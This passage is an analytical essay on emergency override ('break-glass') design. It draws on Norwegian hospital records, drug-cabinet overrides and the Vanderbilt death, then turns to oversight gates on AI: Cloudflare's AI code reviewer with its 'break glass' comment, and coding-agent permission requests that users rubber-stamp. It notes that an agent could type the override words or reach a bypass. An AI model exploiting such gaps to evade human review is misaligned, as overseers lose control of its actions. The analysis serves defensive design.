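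*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, lists some common additions to the override. The doctor may have to retype her password, the access may expire after a set time, and the override may open only part of the record, so that she has to repeat it for the rest. Hystad also notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access when it is unclear whether to grant it, whereas hospitals allow it, because a doctor who lacks information may harm the patient.

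In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information in an emergency and to record and examine activity in the systems that hold this information. The rule does not require a break-the-glass screen and, like NIST's control on audited overrides, leaves each organisation to decide what counts as an emergency.

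### How often Norwegian staff used the override

In the best-known measurement, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital record system in Norway. They concluded that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. They also thought it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons given for overrides were uninformative or came from a preset list.

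Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite the study for the commonly repeated figures that staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records through the override and that about 45% of users did so. Hystad describes what appears to be the same research, crediting Rostad's later doctoral thesis, and reports 54,096 uses in one month at eight hospitals in central Norway. The two accounts are consistent if 54,096 is the number of *records* that staff opened this way, which is just over half of 100,000. The number of uses would then be higher, because several people can override the controls for the same patient.

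Yeng and colleagues give the number of staff as 12,298, but it is unclear from their wording whether this counts all users or only the 45% who used the override. If it counts all users, about 5,500 people used the override. If it counts only the 45%, the system had about 27,000 users.

Norwegian record systems have two overrides, which one widely used product calls "blue-light" and "green-light" access. Blue-light access is for real emergencies, and the health sector's code of conduct requires hospitals to follow up each use as a deviation from normal practice. Green-light access is for legitimate work that the normal permissions don't cover, such as treating a patient whom another department has just sent over. Hystad's figure of 54,096 refers to green-light access, so it indicates how badly the normal permissions fitted the work, not how often patients were in danger.

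Hystad also cites a 2008 project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where overrides accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. The earlier figure of a half was a share of patients, so the two don't show that use had fallen. A third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. In the project's interviews with 17 frequent users of the override, about half called it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

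For his own study, Hystad questioned panels of users and system administrators in several rounds. They reported that extensive use of overrides was still necessary to protect patients, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs. All these measurements are more than ten years old, so they are a poor guide to today's rates. But they show that an emergency control can come into routine use, without systematic review, when people need it for ordinary work.

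### The cost of reviewing every override

Break-the-glass access relies on later review to deter misuse. The table shows how many full-time reviewers the eight Norwegian hospitals would have needed to review every override. It assumes at least 54,096 overrides a month and 150 working hours a month for each reviewer.

| Time for each review | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,803 | 12 |
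| 5 minutes | 4,508 | 30 |
| 15 minutes | 13,524 | 90 |

A reviewer might be able to read the log entry and glance at the patient's appointments in two minutes, and might have time to phone the ward in fifteen. A call would often be necessary, because a reason picked from a list without thinking gives the reviewer nothing to check.

The hospitals could instead review a random 1%, which at five minutes each would take about 45 hours a month. An employee who looked up a neighbour once would have a 99% chance of escaping review, and one who did it ten times would still have about a 90% chance. Even if the sample included the lookup, the reviewer would have to recognise that the stated reason was false.

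Some staff read records they shouldn't. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted reading records without a professional reason at least once. In another, 13.6% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital said the same. People may under-report this, and the surveys do not establish how many used an override, since an employee with broad normal access can snoop without one.

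Software can help choose which entries to review. Yeng and colleagues tested nine machine-learning methods on a simulated year of logs from an invented hospital with 53 employees. The test data included 101 cases in which a user did something malicious on a given day, and the methods that missed the fewest detected about 89 of them. However, the simulated attackers had stolen someone's account, read more records than real staff and often ignored the normal workflow, so they should be much easier to detect than a nurse who looks up one neighbour. The methods were worse at separating ordinary days from merely unusual ones, and about a third of the days the best method flagged were ordinary. Yeng and colleagues warn that real logs are noisier, so the results would probably be worse in a working hospital.

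If the payments company's engineers opened the envelope twice a year, a manager could spend an afternoon reviewing each case, reading the changes and talking to the person who made them. If the engineers bypassed the gate fifty times a day, fifteen-minute reviews would take more than twelve hours a day, and the company would soon stop doing them properly. An audit trail therefore cannot make up for a bypass that is too easy to use, because the trail becomes a weaker deterrent as the number of uses rises.

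### When frequent overrides mean the rules are wrong

If a hospital finds 54,000 overrides in a month and nearly half its users need the override, the cause is more likely to be wrong permissions than staff misconduct. In the survey of 395 staff, 26.5% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing parts of their job. Rostad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons in the log as a starting point for working out what access people needed, so that hospitals could provide it without an override.

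Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care. Norway has moved in that direction with what it calls decision-based access. If a surgeon decides that a patient should come back for a check-up in a year, the system records that decision and, a year later, lets the doctor doing the check-up open the file, even if he has never met the patient. He doesn't need break-glass access, and the log links his access to a specific piece of treatment.

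The payments company could likewise use its bypass log to identify routine repairs that its gate should approve in advance. The remaining bypasses might then be few enough for someone to review properly.

A hospital can also reduce overrides by giving everyone more access, but a curious employee can then read a neighbour's file without getting a warning or having to invent a reason. When Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway introduced decision-based access in 2012, users complained that frequent overrides were cumbersome. Hystad reports that the hospital gave them wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because of these complaints and partly because the software could not fit every user's work. In the Oslo survey, 51.9% of respondents agreed at least slightly that they could read confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility.

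The number of overrides is therefore a poor target on its own, because a company could reduce it to zero by removing the gate. Managers also need to look at what the normal rules now allow and whether anyone still checks it.

### Taking a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order

Many hospitals keep drugs on the ward in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised cupboard that records who takes what. A doctor enters an order, a pharmacist checks it, and the nurse can then find the drug under the patient's name and take it out. In an emergency, the nurse can use an override to take a drug before the pharmacist has reviewed the order. Skipping this review exposes the patient to mistakes by the doctor or nurse that the pharmacist might have noticed.

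The cabinets seem to make drug handling safer when people use them as intended. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 publications on them. In one Australian emergency department, the rate of errors in selecting and preparing drugs fell from 1.96% to 0.69% after it installed the cabinets. Several other studies identified frequent overrides in non-urgent situations as a danger.

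The most useful measurement in the review comes from a 2022 study by Paterson and others in an American emergency department. They compared the time at which the pharmacist verified each order with the time at which the patient received the drug. For about 27% of the drugs that nurses took by override, the override saved no time, because the pharmacist had verified the order early enough for the patient to get the drug just as soon without it. The nurses could not have known this in advance, and they may have been right to expect a delay. The other 73% were not necessarily emergencies, because a nurse can give a drug before the pharmacist has checked it even when the patient doesn't need it urgently.

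The payments company could run the same test on its bypasses. If the gate was working again before a bypassed repair took effect, waiting would have done no harm. One such case is weak evidence about the engineer's judgement, but if most of her bypasses fit that pattern, she is probably using the credential to avoid the queue or misjudging how long the gate takes to recover.

Jung and colleagues report several causes of unnecessary overrides. One study attributed them to inconsistent procedures and confusion about which overrides the hospital permitted, both of which may result from poor training. Another found that inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet encouraged nurses to work around the normal steps. Paterson and others worried that overriding could become a habit, and recommended regular retraining and entering an order before overriding.

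Pharmacists can also simplify the override rules. In one project, they reviewed which drugs nurses could take by override, and the list grew from 80 to 106, while the cabinet settings that specialists had to maintain fell from 5,600 to 541. The longer list may be easier to follow if every cabinet applies it the same way, though it sounds less safe. Jung and colleagues don't report whether the change prevented any errors.

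### The death at Vanderbilt in 2017

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used a drug cabinet's override to fetch a sedative but took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead. The *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, contains the inspectors' findings.

The patient had come into hospital two days earlier with bleeding in the brain and was doing well enough to leave intensive care. She was due for a full-body scan but was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. Her doctor ordered two milligrams of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the cabinet system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

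The patient's nurse asked a colleague, who was helping across the unit that day, to take Versed down to the scanner. The colleague could not find it in the cabinet, so she switched to the override, typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the list, while talking to a trainee. At 2:59 the cabinet dispensed vecuronium, a paralysing drug. Nobody had ordered it for this patient, and no pharmacist checked the withdrawal.

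She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not look at the name again. In the radiology department she confirmed the patient's identity, gave the injection and left. Technicians could see the patient on camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. They thought she had closed her eyes because of the light. One technician guessed that the patient had been alone for about half an hour before a porter noticed she was unresponsive. Doctors restarted her heart, but she had suffered severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

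The pharmacist had approved the correct drug ten minutes before the override, so the nurse had no check to wait for. By switching to the override, she lost a different protection, because the normal screen would have offered only drugs ordered for the patient. She probably did not think of this as a safeguard. People who use a bypass tend to think about the obstacle in front of them and may not realise what else they are turning off.

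The cabinet logged the withdrawal to the minute, which helped the inspectors reconstruct what had happened, but the patient's medical record contained no entry for the vecuronium. The nurse told the inspectors that her manager had said a new computer system would enter it automatically.

### What followed

The hospital dismissed the nurse in January 2018. That autumn, the inspectors found that the hospital had not reported the death to the state health department, although the law required it. They judged that the hospital's failures put all its patients in immediate jeopardy. HealthLeaders (2018) reported a federal notice that Medicare would stop paying Vanderbilt for patients admitted after 9 December. The agency accepted the hospital's plan of correction on 29 November, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

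In 2022 a Nashville jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The case against her is that she missed several chances to stop. The hospital's policy allowed staff to take a high-risk drug before a pharmacist's review if delay would harm the patient, but here the alternative was to reschedule a scan. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that opposed the prosecution, acknowledges in *avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that both the vial and the cabinet's screen carried visible warnings. She read part of the vial's label without checking the name. She also left the patient unmonitored, although even the drug she meant to give can suppress breathing.

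The case against the system starts with the cabinet, which let a nurse find a drug by typing two letters and released vecuronium, a paralysing agent, for a patient who had no order for it. The hospital's policy listed vecuronium as a high-risk drug but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who received such drugs. The radiology nurses had refused to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring, but the patient's own nurse told the technician that monitoring would not be needed. The nurse who made the error later told the state nursing board that overrides were part of daily practice at the hospital. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her account is consistent with the unnecessary overrides that researchers have found elsewhere. *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, argues that the same error could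 happen anywhere because many hospitals have the same weaknesses.

ECRI adds that the threat of prosecution does not prevent mistakes, since people don't intend to make them, and that it discourages staff from reporting them. The review of each break-glass use also depends partly on what the user is willing to report. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a wrong command may say less than this nurse, who told the doctor about her mistake the same afternoon.

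A jury could reasonably find the nurse negligent, and the cabinet could still be badly designed. The argument about the cabinet's design is more useful to someone designing an override, because the designer cannot choose who will be on duty or how distracted she will be. Besides convenience use and lockout, the incident shows another danger, that a person with no bad intention may let through a wrong action that the oversight gate would normally be there to catch.

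### Narrower overrides

Jung and colleagues report several proposals that would limit what an override can release. One article on the Vanderbilt death recommends removing paralysing drugs from most cabinets, so that only people with the right training can reach them. It also suggests limiting the use of brand names and requiring five letters in a search instead of two. Typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. Removing the drugs altogether is a stronger measure, but doctors sometimes need them quickly to put a patient on a ventilator, so the hospital must then provide another fast supply.

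Another article proposes that the nurse first choose the medical reason for the override, and that the cabinet use that reason to control access. If it offered only drugs suitable for that reason, a nurse who chose "anxiety" would presumably never see a paralysing agent. The reason would then affect what she could do, whereas the reasons in the Norwegian logs were mostly just for a reviewer to read later. A false reason would also be less useful, because it would give her access to the wrong drugs.

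This is another reason for the payments company to prefer a credential that releases one named change from the queue. With an open command line at three in the morning, the engineer could apply the repair to the wrong server, much as the nurse took the wrong vial to the patient.

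## How much friction: two randomised trials and a cost calculation

Narrowing an override limits the damage from each use, but the designer still has to decide how hard it should be to use. We can't tell from the Norwegian logs how many employees would have turned back at a more awkward screen, but two American trials compared doctors who faced different obstacles. In one, the software blocked a dangerous combination of drugs unless the doctor took an inconvenient extra step. In the other, doctors who prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic only had to type a reason.

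### A nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors about drugs that interact badly. Doctors ignore many of the warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn that the large number of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones too.

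Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania expected a more forceful alert to work better. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes three strengths of alert. A soft stop only warns the doctor, while a hard stop blocks the order. A nearly hard stop blocks the order unless the doctor certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it.

Strom and his colleagues tried a nearly hard stop on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when a doctor ordered both drugs, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, a window displayed a message that the system could not process the order. The doctor could get past it by entering the only accepted reason, preventing a particular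 kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist.

From August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to this alert or to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the nearly hard stop, 57.2% of 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the nearly hard stop (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%).

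The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, but the difference is so large that timing alone is unlikely to explain it. A pharmacist who phoned after fifteen minutes could have changed the doctor's mind too late to be counted, and a doctor who was blocked could have reordered the drug after eleven minutes.

The trial was due to last seven months but ended after six because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm.

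A phone call to the pharmacist would have released either drug. Perhaps the doctors believed the message that the system could not process the order, or put off the call because they were busy. The time needed to use a bypass therefore includes the time someone takes to decide to use it. If the payments company measures only how quickly an engineer can fetch the envelope, it could miss twenty minutes she spends wondering whether she is allowed to fetch it.

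Clinicians with the nearly hard stop dropped the order after 111 of the 194 alerts. If they had behaved like the comparison group, they would have dropped it after about 26. The alert therefore changed about 85 responses and caused four serious delays, or roughly 21 changed responses per delay. It did more good than harm only if a delay is less than 21 times as bad as letting one of those orders through. Many of the 85 patients would never have bled, whereas a patient who urgently needs warfarin may develop a clot during three days without it. The ratio also includes only the delays that the researchers noticed.

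The ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously help that withholding it from half the clinicians was unethical. It agreed on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm and stop early if they found any. Without that monitoring, the alert would have looked like a fourfold improvement with no drawback.

Later reviews have not settled how hard a stop should be. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) includes alerts that a third party can override in its definition of hard stops, and describes hard stops as increasingly common but sometimes problematic. According to TechTarget's account of the review, one study suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because they rarely encountered them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on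 Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found most of them methodologically weak. Only 13 were randomised trials, and only two of those concealed which group the next participant would join, which is the purpose of allocation envelopes.

### Typing a reason for an antibiotic

The antibiotic trial used much less friction. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) studied visits for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics do not help. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months:

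- Accountable justification prompted the clinician to type a reason for the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record.
- Peer comparison sent each clinician a monthly email comparing her rate of unnecessary prescriptions with the rates of those who wrote the fewest.
- Suggested alternatives offered other treatments on the ordering screen.

All the clinicians, including those in the control group, received training in the prescribing guidelines. The table shows the percentage of visits in which a clinician prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. The figures for the year after the measures stopped come from CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

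| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of follow-up | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |

(The figures for month 18 and the start of follow-up differ slightly, presumably because the researchers used different statistical adjustments.)

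Rates fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to type a reason and by 11 in the control group. The researchers attributed the remaining 7 points to the typed reason (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison accounted for about 5 points, and the effect of suggesting alternatives was not statistically significant.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports an earlier, smaller pilot of the same measures. Unnecessary prescriptions for these infections fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits, but none of the three measures had a significant effect on them. The training may have caused much of the fall, or the clinicians may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a 2020 review, gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for the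 pilot, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, so it is only weak evidence against the main trial.

The benefit of typing a reason faded quickly once the prompts stopped. The group's rate was 8.1 points below the control group's at the start of the follow-up year and 1.6 points below at the end, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, while the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of their self-image. In Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic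 Overuse* (2017), Linder says it may make sense for clinics to keep both measures permanently, since they cost so little.

### From prescriptions to bypasses

The trials make it more plausible that friction discourages people from using emergency credentials for convenience, and they suggest that even a little friction can help if colleagues may see the reason given for using them. But the trials are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for engineers who run AI systems.

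The researchers could count unnecessary prescriptions automatically because guidelines specified which infections did not need antibiotics. No comparable guideline lists the repairs that justify bypassing an oversight gate, so a reviewer would have to judge each case. Clinicians also prescribe often enough for a monthly comparison to be informative. If six engineers open an envelope twice a year between them, a ranking would mostly reflect who was on call.

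Delay could also do more harm at the payments company. A hospital patient may be able to wait an hour for an antibiotic while the doctor phones the pharmacist, but an hour's delay at the company could outlast the whole emergency. An engineer could also have a language model write a convincing reason in a few seconds, which would remove most of the effort of typing one, though she would still have to put her name to it.

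The medical evidence is narrow. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a 2025 review of 50 studies, found that 30 had quasi-experimental designs, which lack full random assignment. Of the 50 studies, 34 dealt with ineffective care, and 15 of those were about antibiotics. The clinicians in Meeker's trial were volunteers from selected practices, who may have been unusually willing to change.

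### The yearly cost of a bypass

A company can still compare designs by estimating what each would cost in a year:

*C* = *N*ₑ(*c*·*d* + *q*·*K*) + *N*ₜ·*u*·*H*

The part before the plus sign outside the brackets is the cost of delay and lockout in genuine emergencies, and the rest is the cost of convenience use. The next table defines the symbols and gives invented values for the payments company.

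| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N*ₑ | Genuine emergencies a year | 2 |
| *c* | Cost of each minute's delay | $1,000 |
| *d* | Minutes needed to open the bypass | Depends on the design |
| *q* | Chance of a lockout in an emergency | Depends on the design |
| *K* | Cost of a lockout | $500,000 |
| *N*ₜ | Occasions a year when someone is tempted to skip the gate | 200 |
| *u* | Share of those occasions that end in convenience use | Depends on the design |
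| *H* | Expected harm from each convenience use | $5,000 |

Suppose the company is choosing between a button on the approval screen, an envelope in the office safe, and an envelope in an off-site safe that two keyholders must open together.

| Design | *d* | *q* | *u* | Emergencies | Convenience use | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | $2,000 | $100,000 | $102,000 |
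| Office safe | 15 | 0.02 | 0.002 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| Off-site safe, two keyholders | 120 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | $290,000 | $200 | $290,200 |

For the office safe, each emergency costs $15,000 in delay and an average of $10,000 in lockouts, so two emergencies cost $50,000. Engineers also open the envelope for convenience on 0.2% of 200 occasions a year, or once every two and a half years, which adds $2,000.

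One-click access costs little in an emergency, but engineers misuse it for convenience twenty times a year. Keeping the envelope in the office safe prevents nearly all of that misuse. Using the off-site safe instead cuts the cost of misuse by another $1,800 but adds $240,000 to the cost of emergencies. The off-site safe would cost more than the office safe even if delay cost nothing, because it causes more lockouts. It would become cheaper only if the company expected each misuse to cause more than about $667,000 of harm.

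### Changing the assumptions

The numbers are invented, so the table below tests how wrong they could be before the answer changes. Each row changes one value and leaves the others alone.

| Value | In the example | Where one click and the office safe cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a minute's delay | $1,000 | About $2,720 |
| Genuine emergencies a year | 2 | About 4 |
| Tempting occasions a year | 200 | About 98 |
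| Harm from each convenience use | $5,000 | About $2,450 |
| Time to open the envelope | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Chance of lockout with the envelope | 2% | 7% |
| Convenience use with the envelope | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The cost of a minute's delay is probably the easiest of these to estimate, and it varies greatly between companies. A large payments firm might lose far more than $2,720 a minute, which would make the button cheaper than the envelope even with all the misuse. A firm whose agents tidy up internal documents might lose almost nothing, so it should usually wait for the gate to recover.

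The answer depends much less on how well the envelope deters people. The button would become cheaper only if engineers opened the envelope for convenience more than 26 times as often as the example assumes. This margin supports choosing a cheap numbered envelope.

It has less room for error on lockouts. A circular dependency like Google's could raise the chance of a lockout to nearly 100% in some emergencies. If that happened in both of the year's emergencies, the office safe would cost over $1 million. Drills can find such faults, but measuring a small probability takes many drills. After 50 drills without a failure, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure was below about 6%, assuming the drills resemble real emergencies.

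The hardest value to estimate is how often engineers who are tempted to use the credential for convenience actually do so, because nobody logs the times an engineer felt impatient but waited. Cloudflare's 0.6% override rate for its AI code reviewer can't be used instead, because engineers probably weren't tempted to override the reviewer on most of the changes counted. A company could ask its engineers, or count the proposed repairs that wait longer than some limit and treat those as the tempting occasions.

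### Friction that costs little time

In all three designs, more protection against misuse makes the bypass slower, but the antibiotic trial suggests a way to weaken that trade-off. Suppose the company keeps the button but makes the engineer type a reason, which is sent immediately to her colleagues. If this takes two minutes and has a 0.2% chance of locking her out, the two emergencies cost $6,000 a year. This design is then cheaper than the office safe if the button is used for convenience on less than 4.6% of tempting occasions, which is less than half the rate for the plain button.

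At the end of Meeker's trial, clinicians who had to type a reason wrote unnecessary prescriptions about 60% less often than the control group. If engineers responded in the same way, convenience use would fall to 4% and the yearly cost to $46,000. That is too close to $52,000 to be conclusive, since the inputs are invented and the trial may not apply to engineers. But the result is enough to justify adding the typed reason and the notice to any design, including the envelope. The nearly hard stop also changed behaviour, but it caused problems for patients who needed their drugs.

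### What the formula omits

The harm from convenience use is an average, and most of it can come from a rare catastrophe that never appears in a company's records. Suppose one convenience use in 10,000 destroys customer data and costs $50 million. That possibility adds $5,000 to the expected harm of each use, doubling the figure in the example. At twenty uses a year, it would happen once every 500 years on average. A company that estimates the harm from its own history will therefore probably underestimate it. Even in a correct average, a single $50 million loss counts the same as ten thousand losses of $5,000, although the single loss might bankrupt the company.

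The formula also leaves out another catastrophe, theft. An attacker or an AI agent that reached the button could send harmful changes through the gate at any time, not only on the 200 occasions when an engineer felt impatient. An envelope in a safe is much better protected against this. For a company whose agents have broad access to its servers, that protection may matter more than saving a few thousand dollars a year.

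The formula also omits what a company learns from near misses. Frequent bypasses can reveal a badly written rule, as they did in the Norwegian hospitals. Under a stricter design, engineers would wait instead, and managers might never hear about the problem. A company can also learn from a lockout that nearly happened, such as when someone opened an envelope with only a minute to spare. Neither event adds to the yearly cost, so a company that tracked only that total would have no reason to investigate them.

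Finally, the formula treats the rate of convenience use as fixed, but it may rise as people get used to the bypass, as some hospital staff in Oslo did. Suppose engineers at first use the button on only 2% of tempting occasions. The button would then cost $22,000 a year, less than half as much as the envelope. If the rate grew by half each year as engineers saw colleagues misuse it without consequences, it would pass 5% in the fourth year, and the button would become more expensive than the envelope. A company that had chosen the button based on the first year's figures would then also have to break its engineers' habit of using it.

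## Overriding an AI gate by comment or setting: Cloudflare's code reviewer and coding agents

A company can notice that its staff are bypassing a gate more often only if it counts the bypasses. Cloudflare counts them for an AI system that reviews its engineers' code, and has published one month's total. Companies that make coding agents have instead published how often users approve an agent's requests and how often they switch the requests off.

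### How Cloudflare's reviewer decides

When a Cloudflare engineer wants to change a program, she opens a merge request, a proposal that others check before the change joins the main code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how up to seven AI reviewers read it, each looking for one kind of problem, such as security holes, slow code or departures from the company's engineering rules. They grade each finding as a suggestion, a warning or critical. A critical fault is one that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. Another AI model, the coordinator, removes duplicates and false alarms, then decides what to do:

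| What the reviewers found | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only suggestions | Approves the change |
| Some warnings, but no risk to live systems | Approves it with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| A critical problem, or a risk to live systems | Blocks the change |

A human reviewer can overrule the gate by writing "break glass" in a comment on the merge request. The system then approves the change regardless of what the AI found. It checks for the comment before starting the review, so the override works even when an AI provider is down or the AI reviewer has a bug. This avoids the most obvious circular dependency, but the override still depends on the site that hosts the merge request and the program that reads the comments.

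The two words are not secret, so the bypass has no credential of its own. It is protected by the login needed to comment and by colleagues being able to see who commented. Cloudflare does not say whether an engineer may write the comment on her own change. If the payments company used this design for changes proposed by its agents, it would have to accept the comment only from accounts the agents cannot use, since an agent can also type the two words.

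### What 288 overrides can show

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests and engineers used the override on 288 of them (0.6%), or nine or ten times a day. Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other in its account and says engineers "only needed" the override that often. But it does not report who used the override, how many uses were emergencies, or whether any of the changes did harm. The figure therefore does not establish that the 288 uses were urgent fixes or that engineers trust the reviewer.

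The percentage is also a share of all merge requests, and the gate probably blocked few of them. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer adds up to 7,425 critical findings. If each was in a different merge request, and every override unblocked one of them, engineers overrode about 4% of the blocks. The rate would be higher if some merge requests had several critical findings, which seems likely, and lower if engineers often wrote the override comment before the AI had found anything, perhaps because the reviewer was down. The published figures are therefore not enough to work out how often engineers accept a block.

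Engineers also had little reason to override this gate. It favours approval, half of its reviews finish within 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and only 1% take longer than about ten minutes. Before the AI reviewer, engineers often waited hours for a colleague's first comments. They would have more reason to override a gate that blocked more changes or took half an hour, so the payments company should not expect an override rate as low as 0.6% from a stricter gate.

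Developers can also dispute a finding by replying to it, and the override count does not include these replies. A developer can close a finding just by answering that she has seen it or does not intend to fix it. When she objects to the finding itself, the coordinator considers her reasons and may accept them or argue back. These replies are a sensible part of code review, and they remain on the merge request. But Cloudflare does not say how many there were, or how many concerned critical findings. A company that copied the design would need to count them too, because its engineers could start using replies instead of overrides.

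The total is at least small enough for people to review. At fifteen minutes each, 288 overrides would take 72 hours a month, about half of one person's working time. The Norwegian hospitals would have needed 90 full-time reviewers to do the same. Cloudflare records each override in its monitoring data but does not say whether anyone reviews it afterwards.

### Rules that apply "without exception"

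In a later report on the repairs that followed its 2025 outages, Cloudflare says that AI reviews enforce its engineering rules "without exception" across its entire codebase. The phrase most likely means that the reviewer checks code in every part of the company, since a person can still force approval of a single change with a comment, whatever the AI finds.

The later report also says that code flagged for departing from the rules requires additional manual review, whereas the gate described in April would approve a change with a single warning. Cloudflare may have tightened the gate after April, or one of the accounts may be imprecise. The later report does not mention the override, so it is unclear whether engineers can still use it. If they can, some code joins the main program without passing the rules, which most people would call an exception.

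The payments company can avoid the ambiguity by writing the exception into the rule, so that an engineer deciding at three in the morning doesn't have to guess whether "without exception" applies to her. The rule could require every change to pass the gate unless an engineer releases it with the break-glass credential, in which case a colleague must review it on the next working day.

### How carefully people answer an agent's questions

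Coding agents put a human gate in front of an AI system. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each command or edit. Codex could work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but had to ask before acting outside it. Both have a documented setting that turns these requests off. Anthropic advises people to use its version of the setting only in an isolated environment where the agent cannot cause damage, and lets administrators forbid the setting.

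Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put to them, which suggests that they can be critical when a question is worth reading.

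Some developers admit that they don't read coding agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

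Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one type without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not, so simply warning engineers about the risks may not help. Neither survey used a representative sample, and people may understate their own carelessness.

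Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. It replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused only 13.6% of these requests overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check. Still, the drop in refusals is large enough to make it doubtful that a long series of approvals gives much protection.

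This applies to the payments company's ordinary gate as well as its bypass. An engineer who approves a hundred routine changes in an evening may approve the next one without reading it. That change then gets through unreviewed without anyone using the bypass, and the log shows a proper approval.

### How often people turn the questions off

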